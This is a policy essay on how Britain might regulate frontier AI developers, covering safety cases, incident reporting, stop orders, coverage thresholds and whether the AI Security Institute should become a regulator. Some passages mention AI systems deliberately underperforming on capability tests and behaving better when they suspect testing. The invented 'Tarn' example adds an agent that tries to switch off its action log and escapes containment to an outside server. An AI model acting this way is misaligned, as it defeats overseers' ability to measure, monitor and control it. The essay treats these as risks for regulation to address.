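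A developer could supply a **safety case**, a written argument, with evidence, that it has found and controlled the main dangers. Britain made these compulsory for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its safety case. The developer of a frontier model might argue that ordinary users cannot get help with weapons from it, and attach the results of its attempts to break its own filters. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best, and means the regulator does not have to set a single test in advance.

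Safety cases can also be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company that wants to launch before a rival would have a strong incentive to do the same. The regulator would need staff who could find the flaws in a safety case. It would also need a deadline for its decision, because otherwise it could delay a model indefinitely by asking more questions.

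**Incident reporting** is the easiest of the ten powers to justify. A developer would send a short notice within, say, 72 hours of finding that a model had acted outside its permitted bounds or that somebody had stolen its weights, and a full account some weeks later. Pilots and airlines must report many dangerous events even when nobody is hurt, and accident investigators publish what they learn without assigning blame. AI developers would gain from a similar system because they are making some of the same mistakes as one another.

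An incident would be hard to define. Models often ignore instructions, usually harmlessly, so if the law counted every case, the serious ones would be hard to find. If it counted only cases that caused damage, the regulator would not hear about near misses, which the aviation industry learns from. A sensible test is whether the model got round a control that its developer relied on, even if no damage followed. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fill this gap. According to Business Quarter, it would require technology providers to tell their customers about significant incidents, but Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents regardless of whether it was a customer.

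### Stopping a model

The committee also found that Britain lacks a **power to stop** the deployment of a dangerous model. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers had already asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The term "kill switch" is misleading, because officials could only order a company to turn a system off, and the company would have to obey.

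The orders could be less drastic than a ban. A regulator might restrict a model to customers the developer has checked, require better filters by a certain date, or suspend sales for a few weeks while testers look into a problem. It would probably rely mostly on these smaller powers. The evidence will usually be uncertain, and a regulator that could only ban a model outright would hesitate to act on it.

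Ministers are seeking a comparable power over technology suppliers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments to the cyber security bill that would let a senior minister order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove what they have already installed. The amendments adapt the power that governments used to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. The order goes to the customer in Britain, so it works even if the supplier is abroad and ignores it. But ministers could keep the supplier's name secret. That may make sense for espionage, but much less for a faulty model, because everyone else who uses the model needs to know. The power also would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

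Stopping a useful model does harm, since a hospital may depend on it by then, and defenders as well as attackers use AI to find flaws in software. Smith, who opposes the government's clause, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the EU. These figures do not quite support the case against a regulator. Britain does not have one, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU does have an AI law, so the gap of four percentage points between it and Britain is perhaps a crude guide to the effect of such a law, and that gap is not very large.

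A regulator cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so the committee asked for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. The regulator could require developers to get approval before releasing open-weight models above some level of ability, but only to give notice of models that stay on their own servers. Testers would also have to retrain the open-weight model until its safeguards disappear, as hostile users will. A developer could make approval easier by first offering the model through its own servers for some months, while the company can still withdraw it.

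The committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. An approval rule might therefore restrict a UK university without reaching a Chinese company. It would also burden researchers and small firms, who rely on open weights because they can study and adapt them. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so refusing approval would realistically just allow some extra time to repair vulnerable systems before everyone has access to models with the same hacking abilities.

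### Courts and employees

The last two gaps mainly concern who, besides the regulator, can hold a developer to account. The first is **liability**. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. A hospital that buys a model, for example, may be contractually responsible for faults it could not have detected.

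Parliament could make such terms unenforceable where only the developer could have prevented the fault. An injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular answer. To help, the law could presume that the developer is at fault if it has not kept proper records. A right to sue is of limited use after the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Parliament dealt with this in nuclear power by making operators liable without proof of fault and requiring them to hold insurance or similar cover. It could do the same for AI developers if insurers were willing to put a price on the risk.

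Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector could, so a regulator that hears from them only after they resign will learn of it late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns.

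British law already protects **whistleblowers** who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise about testing may not have breached a legal obligation, so an employee who reports it has to argue that it endangers someone. Binding duties would largely solve this, because breaking them would be unlawful. An Act could also name the regulator as a body that staff can safely report to, and extend the protection to contractors who test models. Companies would worry about trade secrets, with some justification, but a confidential report to a regulator would not disclose them to rivals.

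### How widely the law should reach

The business committee's ten gaps mostly concern the companies that build frontier models. While an earlier bill was still in preparation, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* leaned towards a similar division of labour, in which existing regulators would oversee most uses of AI and the public-safety risks of frontier systems would be handled more centrally. Other proposals would cover much more, and one would cover hardly any existing products.

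The Joint Committee on Human Rights started with the people AI affects, such as prisoners whom software profiles, workers it flags for discipline without good cause, and people whose faces it scans in public places. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single independent regulator for the whole supply chain, from the company that designs a system to the organisation that uses it. The regulator would write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Everyone in the chain would have to exercise **due diligence**, which means looking for risks to human rights and dealing with them, and the requirements would be stricter where the risks were greater. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and the law would ban some uses. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the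 committee's twenty recommendations include a ban on emotion inference, in which software guesses people's feelings.

This would stop a developer and its customer from blaming each other, which is an advantage over regulation by sector. But the new body would need to understand policing, recruitment and welfare as well as computer hacking and biological weapons. It would also overlap with the regulators for data protection and equality, which already deal with some of the committee's examples. With so wide a remit, it could easily spend most of its time on the many complaints about how AI is used and very little on the few companies developing the most advanced AI.

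Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, would keep the existing regulators and put a coordinator above them. His AI (Regulation) Bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators and make sure they took a consistent approach. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let accredited auditors examine their systems, and those that train models would have to disclose whose data they used. Holmes made the case again in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, arguing that regulation and innovation are compatible and that clear principles in law would help businesses as well as the public (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

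His fellow Conservative Lord Harper wanted only a short Act telling existing regulators to apply a set of principles, with no single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton opposed even a cross-sector body. He said that red tape favours established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts", and that Anthropic had sent Mythos to the Institute because safety is in its commercial interest. Young's point about small firms has some force against the Holmes bill, which could reach a shop that uses a chatbot, but little against a law for frontier developers, who can all afford lawyers. His argument about commercial interest looked stronger in June than in September, when two companies launched models that the Institute had not seen.

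Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Human Rights Committee, has also proposed the narrowest law. On 8 September, six days before his committee reported, he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of **artificial superintelligence**, which usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without government help.

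Because a ban on superintelligence would not affect today's products, it would cost businesses little but be hard to enforce. An inspector who waited for proof that a system was superintelligent would act too late. The ban would therefore have to cover an earlier step that an inspector could recognise, such as letting models design and train their successors without human approval. AI companies are already moving in that direction. To enforce the ban, a government would need most of the powers on the business committee's list, if only to know when the ban applied.

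These proposals differ widely in which companies they would cover. A small company that sells software for sorting job applications would have duties under the Human Rights Committee's plan and the Holmes bill, but not under a law limited to frontier developers or under Sobel's ban. OpenAI would be covered by all of them except the ban, which would apply to it only if it tried to build a superintelligence.

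### Which developers the law would cover

Labour's "handful of companies" is clear enough for a manifesto, but a company's lawyers need something they can measure.

**Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most popular measure. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters that the model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with one trillion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about

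6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

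A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with only 1.25 × 10²⁵, and stay well below the threshold. A company could also deliberately keep its total down by training a small model to imitate a large one, starting from somebody else's open-weight model, or arguing that the compute it used to produce training data was not training. An Act could include the compute from all three in the total, but the regulator would need access to the company's records to check it.

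A test of **capability** comes closer to what people worry about. The law might cover any model that can break into a realistic network unaided or give expert help with a pathogen. But nobody would know whether the law applies until the developer has built and tested the model, and a company that would rather not know could avoid finding out by testing badly. The result also depends on how much time and money the testers allow. GPT-6 Astra usually needed well over a day to break into the Zero Energy range, so a test that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded most of its successes as failures. A model might also do badly on purpose if its training had taught it that high scores bring restrictions. Since the Institute's hardest tests now stay useful for only months, the definition could not name a particular test.

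**Revenue** is much easier to check, because companies already publish accounts or file them with the tax authorities. California adds a threshold of $500 million a year for its heavier duties, which spares small firms. But a laboratory funded by billions from investors could train a very dangerous model without earning any revenue, and so could a developer that gives its weights away. A large group could also avoid the threshold by putting its research into a subsidiary with no sales, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

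According to Smith, the clause in the cyber security bill could instead bring a developer under the law as a "critical supplier" because an energy company or a data centre uses its model. This would cover an open-weight model however little compute was used to train it, but not a powerful model that the developer had not yet supplied to any customer.

None of these tests is good enough alone, so it is probably best to use them at different points. Compute could determine who has to notify the regulator, because it is known early, and capability could determine how strict the duties are. Revenue could set the size of fees and fines. The regulator would also need a power to designate a developer that fell below the thresholds, giving reasons that the developer could challenge.

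Britain already does something like this in digital markets, where the Competition and Markets Authority designates a few very powerful firms and writes rules for each. In the June debate on Parallel Parliament, Lord Black of Brentwood pointed out that Google had just announced that publishers would get more control over the use of their work, after the authority imposed binding requirements on its search business. Lord Black has an interest as deputy chairman of the Telegraph's owner, but the example suggests that a very large company can accept British rules without leaving the country.

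### An invented example

The company, model and law in this example are invented. Tarn is an AI developer in Leeds, so the example does not address foreign companies. Parliament has passed an Act that grants most of the powers described above and sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In January, Tarn plans to train a model with 1.25 trillion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. This will take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so Tarn must notify the regulator 30 days before training starts. Tarn submits the compute estimate, its plans for protecting the weights and containing the model, and the name of the director responsible. The regulator must decide whether the plans meet the required standard. An inspector notices that agents in the training environment could reach the internet through a server that the engineers use to download software. The regulator orders Tarn to close that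 route before training begins. It can forbid the training only if Tarn refuses.

By May the model is useful enough that Tarn wants 200 copies to work as agents on the company's own software. Tarn sends the regulator its test results and gives the testers access to the model with the filters off. The model breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten, and in one of them it tries to switch off the record of its actions. The regulator can allow the internal use, allow it with conditions, or suspend it. It sets two conditions. Tarn must monitor the agents live, and the agents may change the code that will train the next model only if a person approves each change.

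In June an agent finds another way out and contacts a server belonging to a university. Tarn's monitors catch it within an hour, and the company reports it the next day. The regulator orders Tarn to pause every agent with any outside connection, sends an inspector and lifts the order after nine days. It tells other developers how the agent got out, without naming Tarn. The Act makes the fine for concealing an accident much larger than the fine for the accident itself, because the regulator might never have known about this one if Tarn had kept quiet.

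Tarn applies to release the model in September. It submits a safety case and an approved auditor's report, and the regulator has 30 days to respond. Under the limit ministers set, mentioned earlier, the filters on a model with this much hacking ability must withstand testers for 40 hours. The testers get past them in four, so the regulator refuses a general release but lets Tarn sell the model to customers it has checked, such as banks' security teams.

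Tarn objects that the test was unfair because the testers knew how the filters worked, while a criminal would have to find out. It first asks officials who took no part in the decision to review it, and they have a week to reply. They uphold the refusal, so Tarn goes to a tribunal. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it.

Parliament decides in the Act how far the tribunal can review the regulator's decisions. It can let the tribunal reconsider the evidence and make its own decision, which protects the company better but requires judges to rule on technical questions that experts dispute. Or it can limit the tribunal to deciding whether the regulator acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. Tarn's imaginary Parliament chose the narrower appeal for restrictions on a model and the fuller one for fines. The tribunal hears the case within 28 days, partly in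 private to protect the details of the filters, with a technical adviser beside the judge. The tribunal upholds the refusal. It finds that the regulator was entitled to give its testers inside knowledge, since outsiders could get such knowledge from former employees or leaks, but that it should have explained this in advance.

Tarn rebuilds the filters, which now last 55 hours, and the regulator approves a general release in late November. Tarn has lost about two months, and a rival may have taken its customers in that time. In December, Tarn asks to publish the weights as well. The regulator refuses because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters. Tarn can appeal again, but it would have to show that the model is safe without filters, or that publicly available models can already do the same things.

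## Whether the Institute should be the regulator or stay separate from it

The regulator in the Tarn example could call on testers skilled enough to get past the company's filters in four hours. Most of the British officials with such skills work for the AI Security Institute, which cannot give orders. Parliament could give the Institute legal powers, or give them to another body and have the Institute advise it.

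### Three designs

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would turn the Institute into the regulator. Developers would need a licence from the Institute to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud companies and data centres would need one if their computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Businesses that build applications on a licensed model would also need one. An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

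This would be a lot of work for an organisation with just over a hundred technical staff. About a hundred of the Nvidia H100 chips that were standard in 2023 can together perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, so some university departments would need a licence for their computers. Yet a cluster of that size would take

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds,

or just over three years at full speed, to train a model that needed a training licence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who don't discuss ControlAI's plan, warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call the Institute's "most critical asset". A higher threshold would remove much of this burden, so it is a flaw in ControlAI's numbers more than in the idea of a combined body.

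ControlAI also writes that the government has already promised to move the Institute from an "advisory to statutory body". That is true, but ministers promised the statutory footing to strengthen voluntary cooperation. They did not promise to make the Institute a regulator.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper, produced with people from industry, universities and civil society, is much closer to what ministers had in mind. It recommends making the AI Security Institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and compares it to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards but is not a regulator. The AI Security Institute would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It would not have to carry out every legally required test, because developers would be responsible for proving their own case and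 could hire private firms to help. It would also have a mandate to share relevant information with sector regulators and the public.

The paper firmly opposes making the Institute a regulator but accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". That leaves the option of creating a separate regulator, with the Institute advising it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new regulator, which Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes as an oversight body "with teeth". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is less definite. The summary of its November report says that the Institute is not a regulator, its voluntary cooperation with companies needs protecting, and the government must decide which risks are acceptable. This fits a separate regulator better than a combined one, but the summary does not name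 a body to hold the new powers.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for both licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the Institute. An Act could do both and still let a body other than the Institute issue the licences.

### What ministers, companies and the Institute have said

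In July 2025 an MP asked about compulsory testing, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation. The answers were vaguer by October, when a member of the Lords asked whether ministers planned to give the Institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd replied that the Institute was committed to rigorous research and that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, but did not say whether ministers had such plans.

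Kanishka Narayan gave a clearer answer in February 2026, when Chi Onwurah asked whether he planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing. In oral evidence that appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that the Institute's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though he would keep the question under review. Seven months later the White House asked two companies to hold back their models, and the Institute's access stopped for 17 days.

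At the same hearing Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that a new medicine needs approval before anyone can sell it, while AI does not. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine. He said that having the Institute work with developers before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards was "an appropriate starting position". In April he described the Institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions. Ministers in effect already use the Institute as a technical adviser, but it lacks the statute that would protect it.

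His position had loosened by the autumn. In a letter to Liam Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining how "existing institutions" needed to respond to AI and was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

Companies do not seem to agree on what rules are needed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta sent representatives to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. Byrne, its chair, complained afterwards of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", and said senior officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act. Anyone who predicts that "the industry" would stop talking to a regulator should therefore specify which companies they mean.

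The Institute's own leaders have said the least on this question. When the government founded the Institute in 2023, it said the Institute would not be a regulator. In the passages that Burnham read from their letter in November, the directors did not ask for a change. But civil servants rarely campaign in public for more power, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want.

### The argument from trust

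The main argument against combining the roles goes like this:

1. Developers show the Institute things it could not easily find out for itself, such as an unreleased model with its filters off and what their own staff are worried about.
2. They do so partly because the Institute cannot punish them for what it finds.
3. If it could fine a company or block a release, the company's lawyers would make sure that staff shared only what the law required.
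4. The government would then know less about the most capable models, and would make worse rules.

The record only partly supports the second step. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given the Institute their models, despite the agreement at Bletchley and even though the Institute had no power to punish anybody. In June 2026, Westminster Brief records, a minister told the Lords that the Institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. The Institute's powers had not changed in the meantime, so its growing skill, and perhaps the companies' hope of avoiding a law, must explain the improvement.

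Developers also know that the Institute talks to regulators. Narayan told the human rights committee that it often speaks to Ofcom, which can impose very large fines. If companies were as nervous as the argument assumes, this might already have deterred them from working with the Institute. But this is only a partial test of the argument, because the Institute presumably gives Ofcom general advice about models and does not pass on the companies' secrets.

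The usual reply is that a legal duty would replace goodwill. That works well for anything Parliament can list in an Act, such as handing over a model by the date on a notice, because a court can tell whether the company complied. It works much less well for candour, because no Act can oblige an engineer to mention a vague worry.

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, lends its new model to the Institute, and a Tarn engineer tells one of the testers that the model seems to behave better when it suspects a test. She has not measured the effect, so Tarn has no duty to report it. If the Institute is the regulator, her remark could delay the release by months, and Tarn's lawyers have probably told her to answer only the questions on the form. If the Institute is an adviser and there is no regulator, she can talk freely, but a tester who decides that the model is dangerous can only tell Tarn and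 write to a minister. If the Institute advises a separate regulator, what the engineer says will depend on what she expects the tester to pass on to it.

Parliament would have to settle in the Act what the Institute must tell the regulator. It could require the Institute to pass on its formal test results and any evidence of serious danger, and let it keep everything else confidential. It could also bar the regulator from fining a company for a fault it had promptly disclosed itself. Companies would probably distrust these protections until they had seen them work a few times. But if the Institute passed on nothing, the regulator would have to rely on what developers chose to tell it.

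The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, caused by a control system the regulator had not properly understood, killed 346 people. A British AI regulator without its own experts, or a right to borrow the Institute's, could make the same mistake. That risk is the best argument for ControlAI's design, because a combined body would always have experts on staff.

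### What other British bodies show

The Tony Blair Institute's paper suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The guardian, who is independent of the health department under a 2018 Act, advises on how the health service should use patients' records. The guardian cannot punish anybody, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law.

One of their best-known cases involved an AI company. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. Early in 2017 the guardian, Fiona Caldicott, told the trust that it had relied on an inappropriate legal basis. In July the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken the law and made it promise to change. Caldicott's opinion mattered partly because the Commissioner could act on it. The case is weak evidence about companies' trust, however,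 because a guardian who gives opinions does not need companies to give her access to their unreleased products.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper cites as a warning the **Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation**, which the government set up in 2018 to advise it on AI and data. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life decided that Britain did not need a new AI regulator, and endorsed the government's plan to make the centre an "independent, statutory body", according to IT Pro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. Ministers never carried out the plan. They closed the centre's outside advisory board in 2023 and renamed what was left the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The paper argues that the lack of independence made the centre less effective. That may be true, but a statute might only have preserved an adviser that nobody had to listen to. The AI Security Institute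 has also been given a new name and a new department while waiting for its statute, though it is much larger and ministers clearly do listen to it.

Air safety is a more useful comparison. The **Air Accidents Investigation Branch** finds out why aircraft crash, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines and pilots. Because the investigators cannot punish anyone, pilots have less reason to hide their mistakes. But the investigators can still require witnesses to answer questions, and obstructing them is a crime.

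In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in Sussex, killing 11 people. The police asked the High Court for the investigators' evidence. The judges released cockpit footage but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, because future witnesses might be less frank. The investigators also examined how the Civil Aviation Authority had overseen air displays, and recommended changes. The investigators could hardly have reviewed the authority's work convincingly if they had worked for it.

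The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency combines testing and regulation. Its scientists check the evidence from drug trials, its laboratories test batches of vaccine before doctors can use them, and it decides what companies may sell. Companies give it large amounts of secret data because they could not otherwise sell their medicines in Britain. A body that can refuse approval can therefore learn more than one that relies on companies to share data voluntarily.

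Scientists broadly agree on how to run a drug trial, so a medicines company knows what to put in its application and the medicines agency knows what to look for. An AI regulator would not have this advantage, because the methods for testing AI are still unsettled. While they are, testers learn a lot from conversations with the people who built the model, and a body that both tested and regulated would probably lose those conversations. In ten years the methods may be settled enough for the medicines agency to be the better example to follow.

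Parliament can give a body a right of access without the power to punish, as it has with the accident investigators, although people who discuss the three designs tend to assume that the two powers go together. It could give the Institute a legal right to test any frontier model and leave licences, fines and orders to a regulator, which would also deal with any developer that refused access. This would meet most of the objection about trust, and the Institute would not need the companies' permission to test their models. It seems better than either making the Institute the regulator or leaving it as a pure adviser.

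### Independence from ministers

A regulator needs more distance from ministers than an adviser does, because ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and a regulator may have to delay a product from a company that is about to build a data centre there. The Department of Energy had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted North Sea oil and policed its safety. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over the safety work, and the government agreed.

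ControlAI wants an independent regulator "under" the technology department, which ministers have since broken up. The Institute is now in the Cabinet Office, so if it became the regulator there, it would be even closer to the prime minister. An Act could move it out, but the government would lose some of the benefit of having it close. The Institute works with the intelligence agencies, and Burnham read its letter out to MPs the day after he received it. An arm's-length regulator might have waited weeks for a meeting. With two bodies, the Institute could stay close to ministers while the regulator stayed independent of them.

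The Tony Blair Institute's paper proposes giving the AI Security Institute "operational freedom and limited political control", even if it remains an adviser. Some of this independence is justified, because an adviser that ministers can close is likely to hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. A director with a fixed term, a budget for several years and a right to publish without ministers' approval would solve most of this problem, even if the AI Security Institute stayed in Whitehall.

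A statute does not guarantee independence. The Competition and Markets Authority is a statutory regulator, but in January 2025 ministers pushed out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. They replaced him with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. To help an AI regulator's board resist that kind of pressure, the Act should let ministers remove members only for misconduct or incapacity, and require ministers to publish their reasons.

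### Staff and money

The most practical objection to having two bodies is that there are not enough experts to staff both. In 2025 the Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but not much for a leading AI researcher. It can also lose its most senior people. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist, as a witness for 13 October and a co-founder of another organisation, Resolution.

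Researchers join the Institute for interesting work and early access to new models. Some would leave if they had to spend their days on licence applications and tribunal evidence, so a combined regulator might lose the experts who are its main advantage. But experts do work for regulators. Narayan told the human rights committee that Ofcom had hired many more machine learning engineers.

A separate regulator would not need to duplicate the Institute. It might pay the Institute to do the testing and manage with 20 or 30 technical staff of its own, enough to understand a test report and notice what is missing. It would also need lawyers, inspectors and investigators. The Institute employs few of these, and the government could recruit them without competing with OpenAI. Some of the technical staff could come from the Institute for a year or two at a time, as long as they did not regulate a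 company they had recently advised.

Existing regulators often complain that they lack money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, from February 2026, counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI and reports their warning that legal powers alone would not be enough. The Tony Blair Institute's paper noted in 2024 that the government had set aside £400 million for the AI Security Institute by the end of the decade, forty times what it had promised the existing regulators. Narayan has since announced a further fund for regulators. If a new regulator also had to depend on whatever money the Treasury could spare, it might have extensive powers but few staff to use them.

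The developers could pay instead. According to the paper, there is a strong case for exploring industry contributions to testing and monitoring, which are normal in other regulated industries. Fees from firms fund the entire Financial Conduct Authority, for example. If an AI regulator cost £60 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay £10 million, a tiny sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

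An AI regulator funded by developers would depend on very few firms. The Financial Conduct Authority collects from tens of thousands of firms, so it can manage without the income from any one of them. If one of six developers left Britain, the AI regulator would lose a sixth of its income, and the other five would know that their threats to leave carried weight. Parliament could reduce this risk by having the Treasury guarantee the budget and recover the cost through a levy. The levy should not depend on how many models the regulator approves, because the regulator would then earn more by approving more. Open-weight developers with little revenue would pay almost nothing, although their models might need just as much testing.

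### Capture by the companies

**Regulatory capture** happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may rely on companies for information, come to see problems as the companies do, or hope to work for them later. Bribery is seldom involved. SCL reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee called the risk in AI "real and growing" and wanted safeguards in both the Institute and the technology department.

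People move between the government and the AI companies. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Anthropic's witness on 13 October was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak founded the Institute. Henry de Zoete, who appeared for the Institute an hour later, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. None of this shows that anyone behaved improperly, and a government that refused to hire people with industry contacts would have few experts. But a company that loses an appeal, or a rival of one that wins, will want to know that the officials were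 not hoping for a job in the industry.

A separate regulator could publish a record of its meetings with developers and require its senior staff to wait a year before joining a company they had regulated. The Institute could adopt milder versions of these rules, but banning its researchers from the industry for a year would deter many recruits, since a spell in government is often one stage in a technical career.

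The Institute could be captured by AI companies even without regulatory powers. Under the voluntary system, it needs each company's permission to test the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of the last one. There is no public evidence that it has done this, and its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have been fairly blunt. But the Institute chooses what to publish, so outsiders cannot rule it out. A legal right to test models would remove this incentive, even if the Institute could not fine companies.

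The Institute also runs dangerous experiments, and one of them went wrong in July. If the Institute had been the regulator then, it would have had to investigate itself and then decide how severely to treat OpenAI for a similar failure. A separate regulator could have inspected both organisations.

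## Whether to grant the powers now or later

Ministers accept that Britain may eventually need binding rules for frontier developers, but say it does not need them yet. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulator to take several years to set up, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will not have one in time.

### Immature tests and outdated rules

The paper nevertheless advised ministers not to rush, partly because researchers did not yet know how to evaluate a frontier model well. A poor test written into an Act might be worse than no test, because a company that passed it could tell customers that the state had found its model safe. In early 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also wanted better methods. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* lists accredited standards and common auditing methods as the committee's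 immediate priority, partly so that regulators would have something sound to apply.

This is a good reason to keep specific tests out of an Act, but not to delay duties that need no test, such as reporting an escaped agent or keeping records of what agents do. Parliament faced a similar problem with steam boilers. The Boiler Explosions Act 1882 set no rules for building boilers, but it made owners report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours and let the Board investigate. Engineers learned from the results.

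Waiting may also slow the science down. In July 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard complained that the AI Security Institute had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing window was too short. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disputed that the Institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). If Maynard was right, a legal minimum testing period would have given the researchers more time to improve their methods.

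A related worry is that Parliament will regulate the wrong thing. The best evidence for this comes from the EU. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a new chapter to a law they had been discussing for over a year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

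Britain's Online Safety Act had the same problem on a smaller scale. ChatGPT came out while the bill was in Parliament, and according to Westminster Brief's record of a later Commons debate, ministers were still looking for gaps in the Act that might leave some chatbots uncovered.

Parliament can correct such mistakes quickly if it wants to. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, because there was then no other way to make one. After cloning provided another way, the High Court ruled on 15 November 2001 that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and by 4 December Parliament had passed a new Act to stop anyone implanting one in a woman. But hardly anyone wanted to clone babies, whereas an AI company that benefits from an outdated definition will lobby to keep it. A law on AI should therefore include an easier way of updating its definitions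 than passing a new Act.

### Investment and the existing regulators

Another argument for delay is that regulation drives investment away. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports the same Lords committee's warning that Britain could miss an AI "goldrush" if it is too cautious. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors feared that a hasty law would make the country less attractive. AI companies can choose where to build and launch first. If British rules cost them more than the British market is worth, hospitals and firms here will get new tools later than those abroad. Narayan told MPs in July that the government's AI growth zones, where data centre developers get faster planning decisions, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment.

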